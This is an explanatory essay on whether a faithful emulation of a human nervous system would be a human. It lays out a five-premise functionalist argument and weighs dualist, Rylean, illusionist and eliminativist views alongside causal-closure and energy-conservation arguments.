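# Would an emulated nervous system be a human? Functionalism and the claim that the soul is a myth

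## The claim that an emulated nervous system would be a human

Some philosophers and scientists hold that a human mind consists entirely of the physical workings of the nervous system. They conclude that if someone copied those workings faithfully enough in another medium, such as a computer, the copy would be a human too. They contrast this with the older view that a soul or ghost inside the body does the thinking, which they often call a myth. The dispute belongs to the philosophy of mind, though much of the evidence people use comes from neuroscience and psychology. No one has come close to making such a copy, and the claim is about what would be true if someone did.

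The nervous system consists of the brain, the spinal cord and the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body. Its signalling cells are called neurons. A neuron has a small voltage across its outer membrane, and signals from other neurons raise or lower it. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires. A brief electrical pulse, or spike, then runs along a fibre to the synapses, where the neuron meets other cells. At most synapses, the spike releases a neurotransmitter, a chemical that drifts across a tiny gap and makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. Someone who touches a hot pan pulls their hand back because spikes from the skin set off spikes in the spinal cord, which set off spikes in the nerves to the arm. Synapses also grow stronger or weaker with use, and neuroscientists think these changes are a large part of how a brain learns and remembers.

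A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and far more synapses. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, or more than four thousand synapses per neuron. Besides this wiring, the network's behaviour also depends on hormones, non-neuronal cells called glia, and chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Nobody yet knows how much of this a faithful copy would need to include.

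An emulation of a brain is a running model that reproduces the internal causal workings of that particular brain, and not only its outward behaviour, at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast this with a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from many examples, trained on everything a woman wrote in her diary. The program may come to write in her style and express her opinions. But if someone asks it about a childhood day that she never wrote down, it will most likely make something up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its author's brain. An emulation would contain whatever trace the day had left in her brain, and would either recall the day or report that it couldn't remember.

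Zanichelli and colleagues call the diary program a simulation. Philosophers tend to use the word more broadly, for any process whose states someone takes to represent the states of something else. In that sense, even a perfect emulation might be only a very good simulation. Whether it would be more than that is one of the questions in dispute.

To make an emulation, researchers would first record the living brain at work. After death they would fix it chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and image these under an electron microscope to obtain a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. They would then fit a computer model to both sets of data and give it a robotic or virtual body through which to sense and act. Complete connectomes exist for a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, and for the adult fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped this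 way is about a cubic millimetre. It contains some 16,000 cells, and people have fully checked the tracing of 104 neurons.

Three philosophical positions recur throughout the debate. Physicalism is the view that everything, including minds, is physical or wholly fixed by the physical. Dualism denies this. Substance dualism holds that a person has, or is, an immaterial soul as well as a body, while property dualism holds that there is only physical stuff but that conscious experience is a non-physical property of some of it. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is what it is because of its causal role, not because of what it is made of.

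Functionalism is the least familiar of the three, and pain is the usual example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple version, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of the state and, unless a stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. In humans, some kind of neural activity plays this role, which philosophers call realising pain. If a silicon state played the same role in a Martian, the Martian would also be in pain. The claim that different materials can realise the same kind of mental state is called multiple realisability.

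### Who said that a device could reproduce the nervous system

Accounts of the claim often repeat the same statement, that if the nervous system obeys the laws of physics and chemistry, we ought to be able to reproduce its behaviour with some physical device. Some accounts attribute it to Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research. Others attribute it to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, one of the field's best-known critics, as a description of a view he opposed.

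Dreyfus wrote the sentence that has been attributed to Minsky. It appears on page 106 of *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), in Dreyfus's own prose, without quotation marks or a reference to anyone else's work. He attributes the idea to an unnamed "committed formalist", as the last move open to someone who believes that formal rules can capture all orderly human behaviour. Minsky is the chief target of the surrounding pages, which may be why the sentence was attributed to him. Minsky probably would not have objected to it. Smith, in *Comments on AI Quotes*, quotes him as calling brains "machines with enormous numbers of parts that work in perfect accord with physical laws". In *Minds Are Simply What Brains Do*, Minsky traces the belief in a separate mental world to the fact that thoughts have no weight or shape, and asks how a cause in either world could affect the other.

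In Dreyfus's passage, the formalist grants that the nervous system may not be a digital computer, and that there may be no formula leading straight from what a person perceives to what the person does. Still, if the system is physical, some device should be able to do what it does. Dreyfus imagines a new sort of analogue computer, which works with continuous quantities instead of separate symbols and is built around ion solutions whose electrical properties change from place to place. Anyone who knew the composition of the solutions could in principle write down their governing equations, and an ordinary "dry" digital computer could solve them. So, given enough memory and time, a digital computer could indirectly reproduce the behaviour of a nervous system.

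Dreyfus accepts nearly all of this. He says we have "every reason to suppose" that the nervous system obeys physics and chemistry, and he sees no reason in principle why someone could not build an artificial agent with a body from components sufficiently like those of a human being. But he denies that this helps Minsky or Alan Turing, the mathematician who worked out the theory of the digital computer. They wanted a machine that would act intelligently by applying logical operations to data about the world. A computer that solves equations about ion solutions is processing information about ion solutions, and Dreyfus thinks it is a confusion to say that it therefore processes the information the brain was processing. Similarly, a computer can in principle reproduce the motion of a plane or a boat to any accuracy, but nobody infers from this that a boat is a computer.

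His formalist speaks only of behaviour. Concluding that the device would have a mind, and then that it would be a human, requires further steps, which people who quote the sentence seldom explain.

### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Nothing non-physical is at work in a human mind.
2. What makes the physical workings a mind is their causal organisation, not their material.
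3. A running emulation really has that organisation and does not merely describe it.
4. There is some level of detail that captures the organisation and that a computer can compute.
5. Whatever has a complete human mind is a human.

Therefore a running emulation of a human nervous system, at the right level of detail, is a human.

"Causal organisation" means the pattern of which states of a system's parts cause which others, including what would happen under other inputs. A film of somebody's neurons responding to a hot pan would show the right cells lighting up in the right order, but it lacks this organisation because it would play the same way if the pan were cold.

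If premise 1 is true, a copy of the physical workings leaves out nothing that has any effect. Premise 2 specifies which aspect of those workings the copy must have. Adding premises 3 and 4 implies that a computer can have that aspect, not just a record of it, and that this produces a complete human mind. By premise 5, such a mind is a human. If any of the five premises is false, the argument fails, although its conclusion might still be true for another reason.

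Someone who rejects only premise 1 might argue that if an immaterial soul does part of the thinking, then even the best possible copy of the nervous system lacks a working part, and we cannot say what the remainder would be. The claim that the soul is a myth answers only this objection. It does not fully establish premise 1, since something non-physical that nobody would call a soul might play a part in thinking. A property dualist can still accept premise 1, so long as she thinks that experience accompanies the brain's activity without affecting it. Many opponents of the conclusion do not believe in souls and reject one of the other premises instead.

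Physicalists disagree about premise 2. Some hold that each type of mental state is a particular type of neural state, so that pain, for example, is the firing of certain nerve fibres. It seems to follow that a machine without such fibres could not be in pain, however closely its organisation matched ours, and this reasoning doesn't involve a soul. Nor does functionalism rule out souls. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, functionalism is officially neutral between materialism and dualism, because it defines mental states by their causes and effects, and the states of a soul could play those roles. Most functionalists are physicalists because they also believe it overwhelmingly likely that only physical states do play them.

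Turing gave an early form of premise 2 in 1950. People had found it suggestive that computers and nervous systems both run on electricity. Turing answered that Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a calculating engine was not electrical, and that since all digital computers are in a sense equivalent, electricity cannot matter to the theory. But he was comparing computing machines, and extending the point to feelings takes a further assumption. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) argues that the whole project of brain emulation presupposes functionalism and multiple realisability, and that physicalism alone does not settle which properties of a brain are relevant. A belief does seem to be defined by its role, since it is hard to see what would be left of it without its links to perception, inference and action, but this seems much less true of the experience of seeing green.

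Someone can accept that organisation is all that matters to a mind and still reject premise 3, on the grounds that a computer working through equations about neurons has the organisation of a computer working through equations. Zanichelli and colleagues define an emulation as a model that matches its target by "implementing" the same internal causal dynamics. If "implementing" is taken in its full sense, premise 3 is true by definition, but the definition cannot show that any program running on an actual machine satisfies it. A critic will want to know what the electrical states of the chips have to do to count as implementing a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues leave questions of consciousness and of preserving a personality out of their survey.

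Some objections to premise 4 are more practical. In 2009 a blog of The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society, ran a sceptical post on reports that researchers had simulated a brain on the scale of a cat's. The blogger asked enthusiasts to say, among other things, which physical properties of the brain a complete simulation may leave out. He wrote that small errors at the lowest level might cancel out as noise or might add up to wild differences in behaviour, and that nobody knew which. A physicist replied in the comments that the argument seemed to rest on an unstated belief in the supernatural. The blogger denied this and said he had claimed only that it was an open question whether a computer could simulate the mind. The physicist had mistaken a doubt about premise 4 for a denial of premise 1, which is easy to do when the premises are not kept separate. Dreyfus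 also doubts premise 4, since he suspects that physics itself may rule out the enormous calculations needed to simulate a brain as a physical system.

The remaining premise, premise 5, is less trivial than it may look. An emulation with a complete human mind would still have no cells or DNA, and no mother would have given birth to it. If "human" names a biological species, the emulation doesn't seem to belong to it, and someone who accepted the other four premises could reasonably call it a new, non-human kind of person. Even if the emulation is a human, that doesn't settle which human it is. A woman could accept that a copy of her brain is as human as she is and still deny that it is her. Mandelbaum separates the question of whether a copied connectome would be enough to produce a mind with a personality, intelligence and experience from the question of whether it would be enough to make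 that mind the original person's.

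## What is said to be a myth: the soul, the inner ghost, consciousness or belief

Someone who calls the mind a myth may mean that there is no immaterial soul, that no hidden inner performance lies behind intelligent behaviour, that conscious experience as most philosophers describe it is an illusion, or that nobody has beliefs and desires. A person can accept any one of these denials and reject the others. These denials have different effects on the claim that an emulated nervous system would be a human, and the denial of belief arguably damages it.

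The word "myth" is ambiguous too. Calling a view a myth may mean that it is false, like the view that the sun goes round the earth. It may also mean that the view is too confused to say anything definite enough to be false, or only that nobody has a good reason to believe it. Evidence about brains can help to show that a view is false or unsupported, but not that it is confused.

### The soul as a thinking thing

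The philosopher René Descartes gave the best-known defence of the immaterial soul. In his *Meditations* (1641), he tries to doubt everything he can. He can doubt that he has a body, since a powerful deceiver might be giving him false perceptions. But he cannot doubt that he exists, because doubting is a kind of thinking and something has to do it. He concludes that he is a thinking thing. Later he argues that God could make separately any two things he can clearly conceive of separately. He can clearly conceive of himself without a body, and of a body without thought, so he concludes that he and his body are two things and that he could exist without it.

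Antoine Arnauld, a theologian who read the book before its publication, replied with an example from geometry. Someone might see clearly that a triangle has a right angle and still doubt Pythagoras's theorem, but it doesn't follow that God could make a right-angled triangle for which the theorem fails. Similarly, if Descartes can think of his mind without thinking of a body, this may show only that he doesn't know enough about his mind.

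Descartes had already offered a different argument, about behaviour, in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He thought we could never tell a machine built like a monkey from a real monkey, but we could tell a machine built like a human from a real human. The human-like machine might utter words, and even cry out when someone touched it in a certain place, but it would never arrange words in new ways to answer whatever people said to it, which even the dullest humans can do. It might also do some things better than we do, but it would fail at others, because each action would need its own arrangement of parts. Descartes held that reason is a universal instrument that works in all kinds of situations. He thought it practically impossible for one machine to contain enough arrangements to cover the whole of life, so he concluded that something other than bodily machinery must do our reasoning.

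I think this is the better of his two arguments, because it makes a definite prediction about machines.

Descartes's prediction has turned out to be wrong. Turing pointed out that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic other machines with the right program, so one set of parts can serve for any number of actions. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a doctrinal Note on artificial and human intelligence whose signatories believe in the soul, accepts that AI can produce text "indistinguishable from human compositions". This doesn't prove that there is no soul, but it removes what Descartes took to be a clear outward sign of one.

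Most philosophers who reject the soul do so partly because they cannot see how it could act on the brain. If they are right that there is no soul, the original person had no soul for an emulation to lack, though the emulation might still lack something else.

### Whether God could give a machine a soul

Turing's 1950 paper also describes a religious argument against thinking machines, which he calls the theological objection. According to this objection, thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and God has given a soul to every man and woman but not to any other animal or to machines, and therefore no animal or machine can think.

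Turing accepted none of this, but he tried to answer it in theological terms. The argument seems to limit God's power, since an all-powerful God could give a soul to an elephant. We might expect Him to do so only if a mutation had also given the elephant a brain good enough to serve the soul. Turing thought the same reasoning applied to machines, even if people find that harder to accept. People who built such machines would no more usurp God's power than parents do when they have children. They would provide "mansions for the souls that He creates".

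Turing then dropped the subject, saying that theological arguments did not much impress him and recalling that people had once quoted the Book of Joshua against Copernicus. Elsewhere in the passage, he wrongly attributes to Muslims the view that women have no souls. *God, souls, and Turing* is a rare defence of the theological objection, which, according to the paper, most people since 1950 have considered as weak as an objection can be. Turing's reply does leave some room for the objection, because it shows at most that God could give a machine a soul, while the objector claims that He has not. Turing could answer that nobody knows whether God would give a soul to a machine that nobody has built.

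If Turing is right, an emulation could have a human mind even if substance dualism is true. But the engineers who copied the brain would have built a suitable home for a soul, and the emulation would have a mind only if God gave it a soul. So this doesn't support the view that copying the brain's organisation is enough to produce a mind.

### The soul as the form of a living body

Aristotle's idea of the soul is quite different from an inner ghost. In *On the Soul*, he calls the soul the form of a living body, meaning what makes its matter the kind of thing it is. If an eye were an animal, he says, sight would be its soul. Plants and animals have souls too, because to have a soul is to be alive in a certain way. Aristotle thinks we need not ask whether soul and body are one thing, any more than we ask this about a piece of wax and its shape.

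Aristotle's account of the soul resembles functionalism. Hilary Putnam, who did much to introduce functionalism into the philosophy of mind, credited Aristotle with seeing that we are interested in the form of minds and not their matter. But Aristotle did not think that any matter would do. He points out that nobody could make a saw out of wool, because wool can't cut. The classicist Myles Burnyeat argued that Aristotle took the matter of an animal's body to be alive from the start, so nobody could transfer its form to something lifeless. On that reading, an Aristotelian would reject premise 2 of the emulation argument, that organisation and not material makes a mind, without believing in anything ghostly.

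The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas adopted Aristotle's account and added that the human intellect, unlike sight, has an activity that no bodily organ performs. He inferred that the human soul can survive death, although he thought existing without a body was contrary to its nature. He also held that in this life the intellect needs images from the body, which is why a brain injury can stop someone thinking clearly.

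The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* restates this picture. It quotes the Catholic Catechism on spirit and matter in a human being: "their union forms a single nature", rather than joining two natures. The same paragraph of the Catechism calls the soul the "form" of the body. In this picture, the soul is not an immaterial part inside a bodily shell. Yet *Antiqua et nova* adds that a person transcends the material world through the soul, and it concludes that artificial intelligence can perform tasks but cannot think.

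The Note is about AI systems, and some of its reasons would not count against an emulation. It objects that the Turing test judges a machine by its responses regardless of how it generates them, but an emulation is supposed to generate its responses the way the brain does. It also says that human intelligence grows out of years of experience in a body, but an emulation of an adult's brain would contain whatever traces those years had left. In a more relevant footnote, the Vatican rejects the assumption that physics or mathematics could fully quantify the mind's functions, and holds that even a future general AI that appeared truly intelligent would "still remain functional in nature". It offers little argument for this beyond its account of the person. Elsewhere in the Note, "functionalist" describes people who value others by the work they can do, which is unrelated to functionalism about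 the mind.

A later text, *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), comes closer to discussing emulation. It is by the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, and describes a culture in which people may come to regard self-awareness as information they could transfer to digital media "more resistant than human flesh". The Commission also worries about people who think of themselves as owning a body instead of being one. Together, these remarks suggest that the person who hopes to move her mind to a computer is the one who believes in a ghost. She could reply that a pattern of causes must always exist in some material, and that changing the material is different from doing without any. In May, the Vatican published the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a more authoritative kind of document, on safeguarding the human person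 in the time of artificial intelligence.

Aristotle's form is hard to call a myth, since living bodies plainly have an organisation that makes them what they are. Aquinas's claim that the intellect works without an organ is easier to attack as false or unsupported. It also conflicts with premise 1, that nothing non-physical is at work in a human mind.

### Ryle's ghost in the machine

Ryle (1949), in *Descartes’ myth*, the opening chapter of *The Concept of Mind*, attacks what he calls the official doctrine. According to this doctrine, everyone has a body, which is in space, obeys mechanical laws and can be observed by others, and a mind, which is not in space, does not obey mechanical laws and can be observed only by its owner. Each person is therefore supposed to live two histories at once, one of the body and one of the mind. Ryle calls this doctrine "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine"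 and admits that the name is deliberately abusive.

Ryle claimed that believing in the inner ghost involves a category mistake, which means treating something as one sort of thing when it belongs to another. He did not claim that scientists had looked for the ghost and failed to find it. In his best-known example, a foreigner visiting Oxford or Cambridge sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, and then asks where the University is. He expects one more institution like those he has seen, but the University is just the way they are all organised. Similarly, someone who has watched a battalion, a battery and a squadron march past has already seen the division. Ryle thinks philosophers make the same kind of mistake when they understand what people do and can do, and then look for the mind behind it.

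Ryle also explains how Descartes came to make this mistake. Descartes accepted Galileo's mechanics for everything in space, but as a religious man he could not accept that human nature was only complicated clockwork. So he supposed that intelligent behaviour must have causes of another kind, and he described them by negating everything he said of bodies, which made minds "bits of not-clockwork". Ryle allowed that the myth had once been useful, because it partly replaced an older habit of describing the mind's faculties as rulers and subjects.

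The university example shows what a category mistake is, but not that dualists make one. Nobody thinks a person could know everything about the colleges, the staff and how they work together and still be missing the University, but many people think someone could know everything about a woman's behaviour and still not know what goes on in her mind. The Philosophers' Magazine gives the case of someone who closes her eyes and pictures a horse. This event happens at a particular time, the horse has a colour and a shape, and no list of what she is disposed to do seems to capture it. The example suggests that there is something inner to explain, though it doesn't support dualism, since picturing a horse may well be a physical process.

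Ryle argues chiefly that the idea of an inner ghost is confused, which makes his argument hard to combine with evidence from neuroscience. Someone who argues that brain injuries show there is no soul treats the soul as an intelligible hypothesis that turned out to be false. If Ryle is right, there was never a proper hypothesis to test. Descartes's prediction about talking machines, however, is some reason to think there was one.

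People who quote "the ghost in the machine" in support of emulation also tend to leave out the rest of Ryle's view. He did not think people are machines. He wrote of "the knowledge that higher-grade human conduct is not of a piece" with what machines do, and later in the book he remarked that a man who is not a ghost in a machine need not be a machine either, since he might be an animal. He thought materialism answered an improper question, because setting minds against bodies and then reducing one to the other was like asking whether a woman had bought two gloves or a pair of gloves.

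Ryle's account of the mind would in a sense make emulation unnecessary. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, he thought that to talk about somebody's mind is to talk about her abilities and her dispositions to behave in certain ways. A robot that behaved as she would in every circumstance would then seem to have a mind like hers, whatever went on inside it. Functionalists kept Ryle's idea that we should not think of the mind as a special object, but they restored the inner states that come between what happens to a person and what she does, and emulation relies on those states.

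### Consciousness as an illusion

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who studied under Ryle, denied the existence of qualia, the felt qualities that experiences seem to have, such as the taste of coffee. Philosophers have often described qualia as private, impossible to put into words, and known directly to the person who has them. In "Quining Qualia" (1988), Dennett imagines two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who have both stopped enjoying their employer's coffee. Chase says that it tastes the same as ever but that he no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says that the taste itself has changed for him, and that he would still like the old one. Dennett asks how either man could be sure, just by attending to his experience, that his description is right. If someone would have to study the men's tongues and brains to find out, it is doubtful that the men know their qualia directly.

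Keith Frankish, a British philosopher, defended the general position in "Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness" (2016). When something appears not to fit with the rest of science, such as moving objects by thought, he says we could revise the science, find a place for the phenomenon within it, or explain why the phenomenon seems to occur when it does not. He recommends the last approach for phenomenal consciousness. On his view, introspection gives people a simplified and distorted picture of their own brain states, so those states seem to have qualities that nothing has.

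The obvious objection to illusionism is that an illusion of pain would hurt, and that hurting is all anyone meant by phenomenal consciousness. Illusionists answer that the illusion consists in how the brain represents its states and reacts to them, with no further feeling. They accept that people have toothaches but deny that a toothache has the special quality it seems to have, which many philosophers find impossible to believe.

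If illusionism is true, it helps the emulation claim a good deal. A common worry is that an emulation might do everything its original does and still feel nothing. An illusionist can reply that the original never had qualia either, and that an emulation with the same introspective mechanisms would be subject to the same illusion. She still has to show that a computer can represent anything to itself, which is part of the dispute about whether an emulation really has the brain's organisation (premise 3). "Myth" is also an odd name for the error illusionists describe, because they attribute the false belief in qualia to how human brains work rather than to a story people have handed down.

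### Belief as a false theory

Paul Churchland, a Canadian philosopher, made the most radical of the four denials in "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" (1981). He starts from the claim that our everyday talk about minds is a theory, which philosophers call folk psychology. It contains rough laws, such as that people who want something and believe an action will get it tend to do it unless something interferes. The theory posits beliefs and desires to explain behaviour. He argues that if the theory is bad enough, we should conclude that beliefs and desires don't exist, as chemists concluded about phlogiston, a substance that burning materials were once thought to give off.

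Churchland thinks folk psychology is a very bad theory. He says it tells us almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, differences in intelligence, or how someone can catch a ball while running, and that it has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks. He also argues that nothing in neuroscience looks likely to match up neatly with beliefs and desires. His opponents answer that folk psychology was never meant to explain sleep, and that it predicts what people will do far better than anything else we have. For example, a woman who says she'll meet a friend at the station on Friday usually turns up.

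Other critics say that Churchland refutes himself, since he apparently believes that there are no beliefs. He compares them to someone defending vital spirit, the special ingredient that people once thought made things alive. This person argues that anyone who denies vital spirit must have none, and must therefore be dead and unable to make a meaningful claim. The argument fails because it assumes that living things need vital spirit, which is the theory in dispute. Churchland thinks the charge of self-refutation makes the same mistake by assuming that only someone with beliefs can assert anything.

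Churchland is a thoroughgoing materialist, so his eliminativism supports premise 1. But if he is right, an emulation could not share its original's beliefs, because there would be none to share. This need not affect the copying. Engineers would copy neurons and synapses rather than beliefs, and a good enough copy should have whatever organisation a better theory of the brain might describe. It would, however, weaken the reasons people give for premise 2, because belief is the mental state that functionalism seems to fit best. Churchland also argues that functionalism could have protected almost any bad theory from refutation. An alchemist, he says, might have defended the spirits he believed in by redefining them as functional states that various materials could realise.

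### Intelligence that no parts could explain

People can give up the soul and still think of intelligence as a power that the parts of the brain could not explain even in principle. We might call this view quasi-supernatural because it exempts intelligence from the kind of explanation we expect for everything else the body does, though it need not involve God or anything immaterial.

Dennett mockingly called the materialist version "wonder tissue". A theorist relies on wonder tissue when she says that the brain does something because of what it is made of, but doesn't explain how and doesn't expect an explanation. The phrase is unfair to someone who thinks consciousness depends on the particular chemistry of neurons, as digestion depends on the particular chemistry of the gut, and who expects scientists to find out what the chemistry contributes, even if she is wrong.

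Replacing the tissue with a soul does not improve the explanation. In Ryle's description of the official doctrine, the mind is a second engine inside the body that has no size or weight and obeys laws no ordinary engineer knows. If someone could discover how that engine works, we could ask whether it could be emulated too, so the soul rules out emulation for good only if nobody could ever describe how it works.

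Turing noticed a related attitude in people who list things that machines will never do. If someone describes how a machine could do one of them, they are seldom impressed, because they think a mechanical method must be "really rather base". Explaining an intelligent act makes it seem unintelligent to them, so no explanation of intelligence could change their minds.

Biologists have been through a similar dispute about life. In 1891 the German embryologist Hans Driesch shook apart the two cells of a newly divided sea urchin egg and found that each could grow into a complete, smaller larva. He came to argue that no machine could do this, since half a machine doesn't turn into a whole one, and that a non-mechanical agency must guide the embryo. Biologists now explain such results without a vital force, because each cell carries a full set of genes and adjusts its development to signals from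 its neighbours. Driesch was right about the machines he knew, but he wrongly assumed that all mechanisms must be like them. Descartes had made much the same mistake about conversation. These two cases are a reason to be suspicious of the claim that no mechanism could ever do what a brain does, though they don't prove that every such argument fails.

The comparison may not extend to experience. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in 1995 that vitalists doubted whether physical mechanisms could do what living bodies do, such as grow and reproduce. Once biologists had shown how they could, the vitalists had little left to ask about. But someone can grant that neurons do everything a brain needs to do and still ask why any of it feels like something. Dennett replied that a stubborn vitalist could likewise have accepted every explanation of growth and reproduction and still insisted that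 being alive was something more.

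## The argument that nothing non-physical acts in the brain

Most philosophers who accept premise 1, that nothing non-physical is at work in a human mind, rely on an argument about causes. David Papineau and Jaegwon Kim developed two of its best-known versions, and Ney (2022) says in *Overdetermination and Causal Closure* that it is widely considered the most compelling argument for physicalism. Suppose a woman on a kerb sees a taxi, wants it to stop and raises her arm. The argument goes as follows.

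- Her wanting the taxi to stop causes her arm to go up.
- Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, meaning a physical cause that is enough to bring it about. So her arm's movement has one.
- People's movements do not regularly have two independent sufficient causes.
- Therefore her wanting the taxi to stop is a physical event.

When a woman raises her arm to hail a taxi, her arm goes up because muscles contract, and they contract because nerves from the spinal cord fire. Those nerves fire because of signals from her brain, and so on back to the light from the taxi that reached her eyes. If this chain has no gaps and her desire is not part of it, then her desire either did nothing or was a second cause of a movement that already had one. Such coincidences do happen, as when two members of a firing squad both hit the prisoner in the heart, but it would be very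 strange if every deliberate movement were like that.

Philosophers call the claim about sufficient physical causes the causal closure of the physical, and they state it in several ways. *Grounding Causal Closure* follows Kim in saying that if a physical event has a cause at a certain time, it has a physical cause at that time. This could be true even if the physical cause produced the event only together with a soul, so the argument needs the word "sufficient". Papineau's version, which *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* adopts, allows for chance by requiring only that physical causes either suffice for an event or fully determine how likely it is. E. J. Lowe complained in *Causal closure principles and emergentism* that physicalists use principles that are not equivalent. One of them, that no physical effect has a non-physical cause, is so strong that it makes the premise about double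 causes unnecessary, and a dualist has no reason to grant it. *Varieties of Causal Closure* describes an even stronger principle, which also rules out physical events having non-physical effects.

For emulation, closure matters more than the conclusion that desires are physical. If closure holds in the nervous system, a complete copy of its physical workings leaves out nothing that affects what the woman does, whether or not her desires are physical.

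Physicists have not always had reason to believe in closure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), early seventeenth-century physics allowed bodies to affect each other only by collision, and Leibniz saw that this left no room for a soul to move anything. Newton's physics was more permissive, and his early followers added mental and vital forces to gravity and magnetism. In the mid-nineteenth century physicists accepted the conservation of energy, which allowed mental forces only if they obeyed strict laws, because a force that arose spontaneously might create energy. Belief in special mental forces became a minority view only in the twentieth century, after physiologists studied nerve cells closely and found no effects beyond those of ordinary physical forces.

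The best-known result of that research came in 1952, when Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations describing how sodium and potassium ions cross the membrane of the squid's giant nerve fibre as its voltage changes. They calculated from the equations that a spike should travel at 18.8 metres per second, and they measured 21.2. This result covers only one squid fibre, and nobody has traced all the spikes that lead to a human decision. Still, human neurons fire by the same basic mechanism, and no one has established that any of them fires without an adequate physical cause. This evidence also helps with the philosopher Justin Tiehen's objection, which Ney tries to answer, that the causal argument is at best circular. It would be circular if people believed in closure only because they were already physicalists.

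Kim also used the argument against some other physicalists. This version threatens premise 2, that organisation and not material makes a mind. Many physicalists deny that wanting a taxi is the same property as any neural property, since an android might want one too. Kim replied that the desire would then compete with the neural state that realises it to be the cause of the action, just as a soul would. If the only solution were to identify each kind of mental state with a kind of neural state, an emulation made of silicon could not want anything. His opponents answer that only independent causes compete. Once the right neural state exists, nothing more has to happen for the woman to want a taxi, so her desire is not like a second bullet. Some go further and say that the desire is a better candidate for the cause than the neural state, because she would still have waved if a different neural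 state had realised it. This seems to contradict closure as stated above, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests restating closure as the claim that earlier physical events determine later ones, or their chances.

### Elisabeth's question and the conservation of energy

In May 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to Descartes to ask how the soul could make the body move if it was only a thinking thing. As she understood it, one thing moves another by pushing it. Pushing requires contact, and contact requires taking up space, which Descartes's soul does not do. Descartes answered that people have no trouble thinking of a stone's weight as something that moves it downwards without pushing on its surface, and that they could think of the soul's power in a similar way. Elisabeth replied that she would find it easier to believe that the soul was material than that an immaterial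 thing could move a body.

Her question has lost some of its force, because physicists no longer think that things act only by pushing. Pitts (2019), in *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation*, points out that in modern physics two fields interact if the equations contain a term involving both of them, and physicists ask for no further explanation of how they interact. A dualist can also give up the claim that souls have no location. Pitts quotes the philosopher William Lycan's suggestion that minds are where they feel as if they are, in the head behind the eyes. But scientists might hope to detect a soul that has a location and a term in the equations.

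Leibniz objected that a soul that moved the body would break the laws of conservation. Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, restate his objection for the brain. If non-physical minds influenced brains, energy would not be conserved there. But energy is conserved in brains, so non-physical minds don't influence them. A brain constantly takes in and gives off energy, so "conserved" here means that the energy inside a region changes only by the amount that crosses its boundary. Cucu and Pitts compare this to the number of people in a room, which changes only when someone goes through a door, provided nobody is born or dies inside.

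Many dualists have tried to describe a soul that moves the body without creating or destroying energy. Lowe suggested that it might slightly change a physical constant, such as the charge on the electron. Cucu and Pitts test this on a very simple field, φ, which has one number at each place and time, and let k stand for the constant that the soul alters. They add the rate at which energy builds up at a point to the rate at which it flows away. For energy to be conserved, the total must be zero. It comes to

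½φ² × ∂k/∂t

where ∂k/∂t is how fast k changes with time. The total is zero wherever k stays the same. Where the soul changes k, energy appears or disappears, so Lowe's proposal fails.

This result rests on a theorem that the mathematician Emmy Noether published in 1918. It shows that a system's energy is conserved if and only if the laws that govern the system stay the same over time. If a soul acts on a woman's brain when she decides to raise her arm, but did not act there a century earlier, the laws for that brain vary with time. Cucu and Pitts therefore tell dualists to accept that energy is not conserved where souls act. Physics gives us reason to expect conservation only where nothing non-physical interferes, and whether anything non-physical interferes in brains is the point in dispute. *The Law of the Conservation of Energy is Unwarranted* similarly argues that all the evidence for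 conservation concerns interactions between physical things.

Cucu and Pitts seem right that nobody can refute dualism by citing the conservation of energy alone. But their own answer commits the dualist to energy appearing or vanishing in living brains, if only in amounts too small for anyone to have noticed. They agree that the way to settle the matter is to study the brain. Pitts has also found a new difficulty for the dualist in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In the simplest model, a soul can influence matter only if its influence is the same at every place and time, which must mean that a human soul has no influence at all. He adds that the difficulty may be smaller in more complicated models.

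### Carroll's argument from known physics

In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, Carroll (2021) argues that physicists already know the laws governing the matter in brains, and that these laws leave no room for another influence. They are part of the Core Theory, which combines the standard model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. The theory does not cover dark matter or the Big Bang, but experiments have confirmed it for collisions in which particles exchange up to 10¹¹ electronvolts of energy. Chemical reactions in living things involve less than 10² electronvolts. For the theory to fail in the brain, physicists would have to be wrong about the range of energies it covers by a factor of more than a billion. Carroll also thinks physicists would have found any unknown field that affected neurons strongly enough to matter long ago.

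Carroll argues that the laws that describe a collision between two particles also hold in something as complicated as a brain, which contains about 10²⁷ particles, because the equations are local. An electron responds only to the fields at the point where it is, so it behaves the same way in a rock and in a brain. By the standards of particle physics a brain is also nearly empty, with fewer than one particle in every hundred thousand of the tiny volumes that Carroll takes as a unit. Anyone who thinks that minds alter the behaviour of matter should say which part of the equations changes and how. To show how hard this is, Carroll imagines that every electron could be happy or sad. The additional states would change the rate at which electrons scatter off one another, and experiments rule this out.

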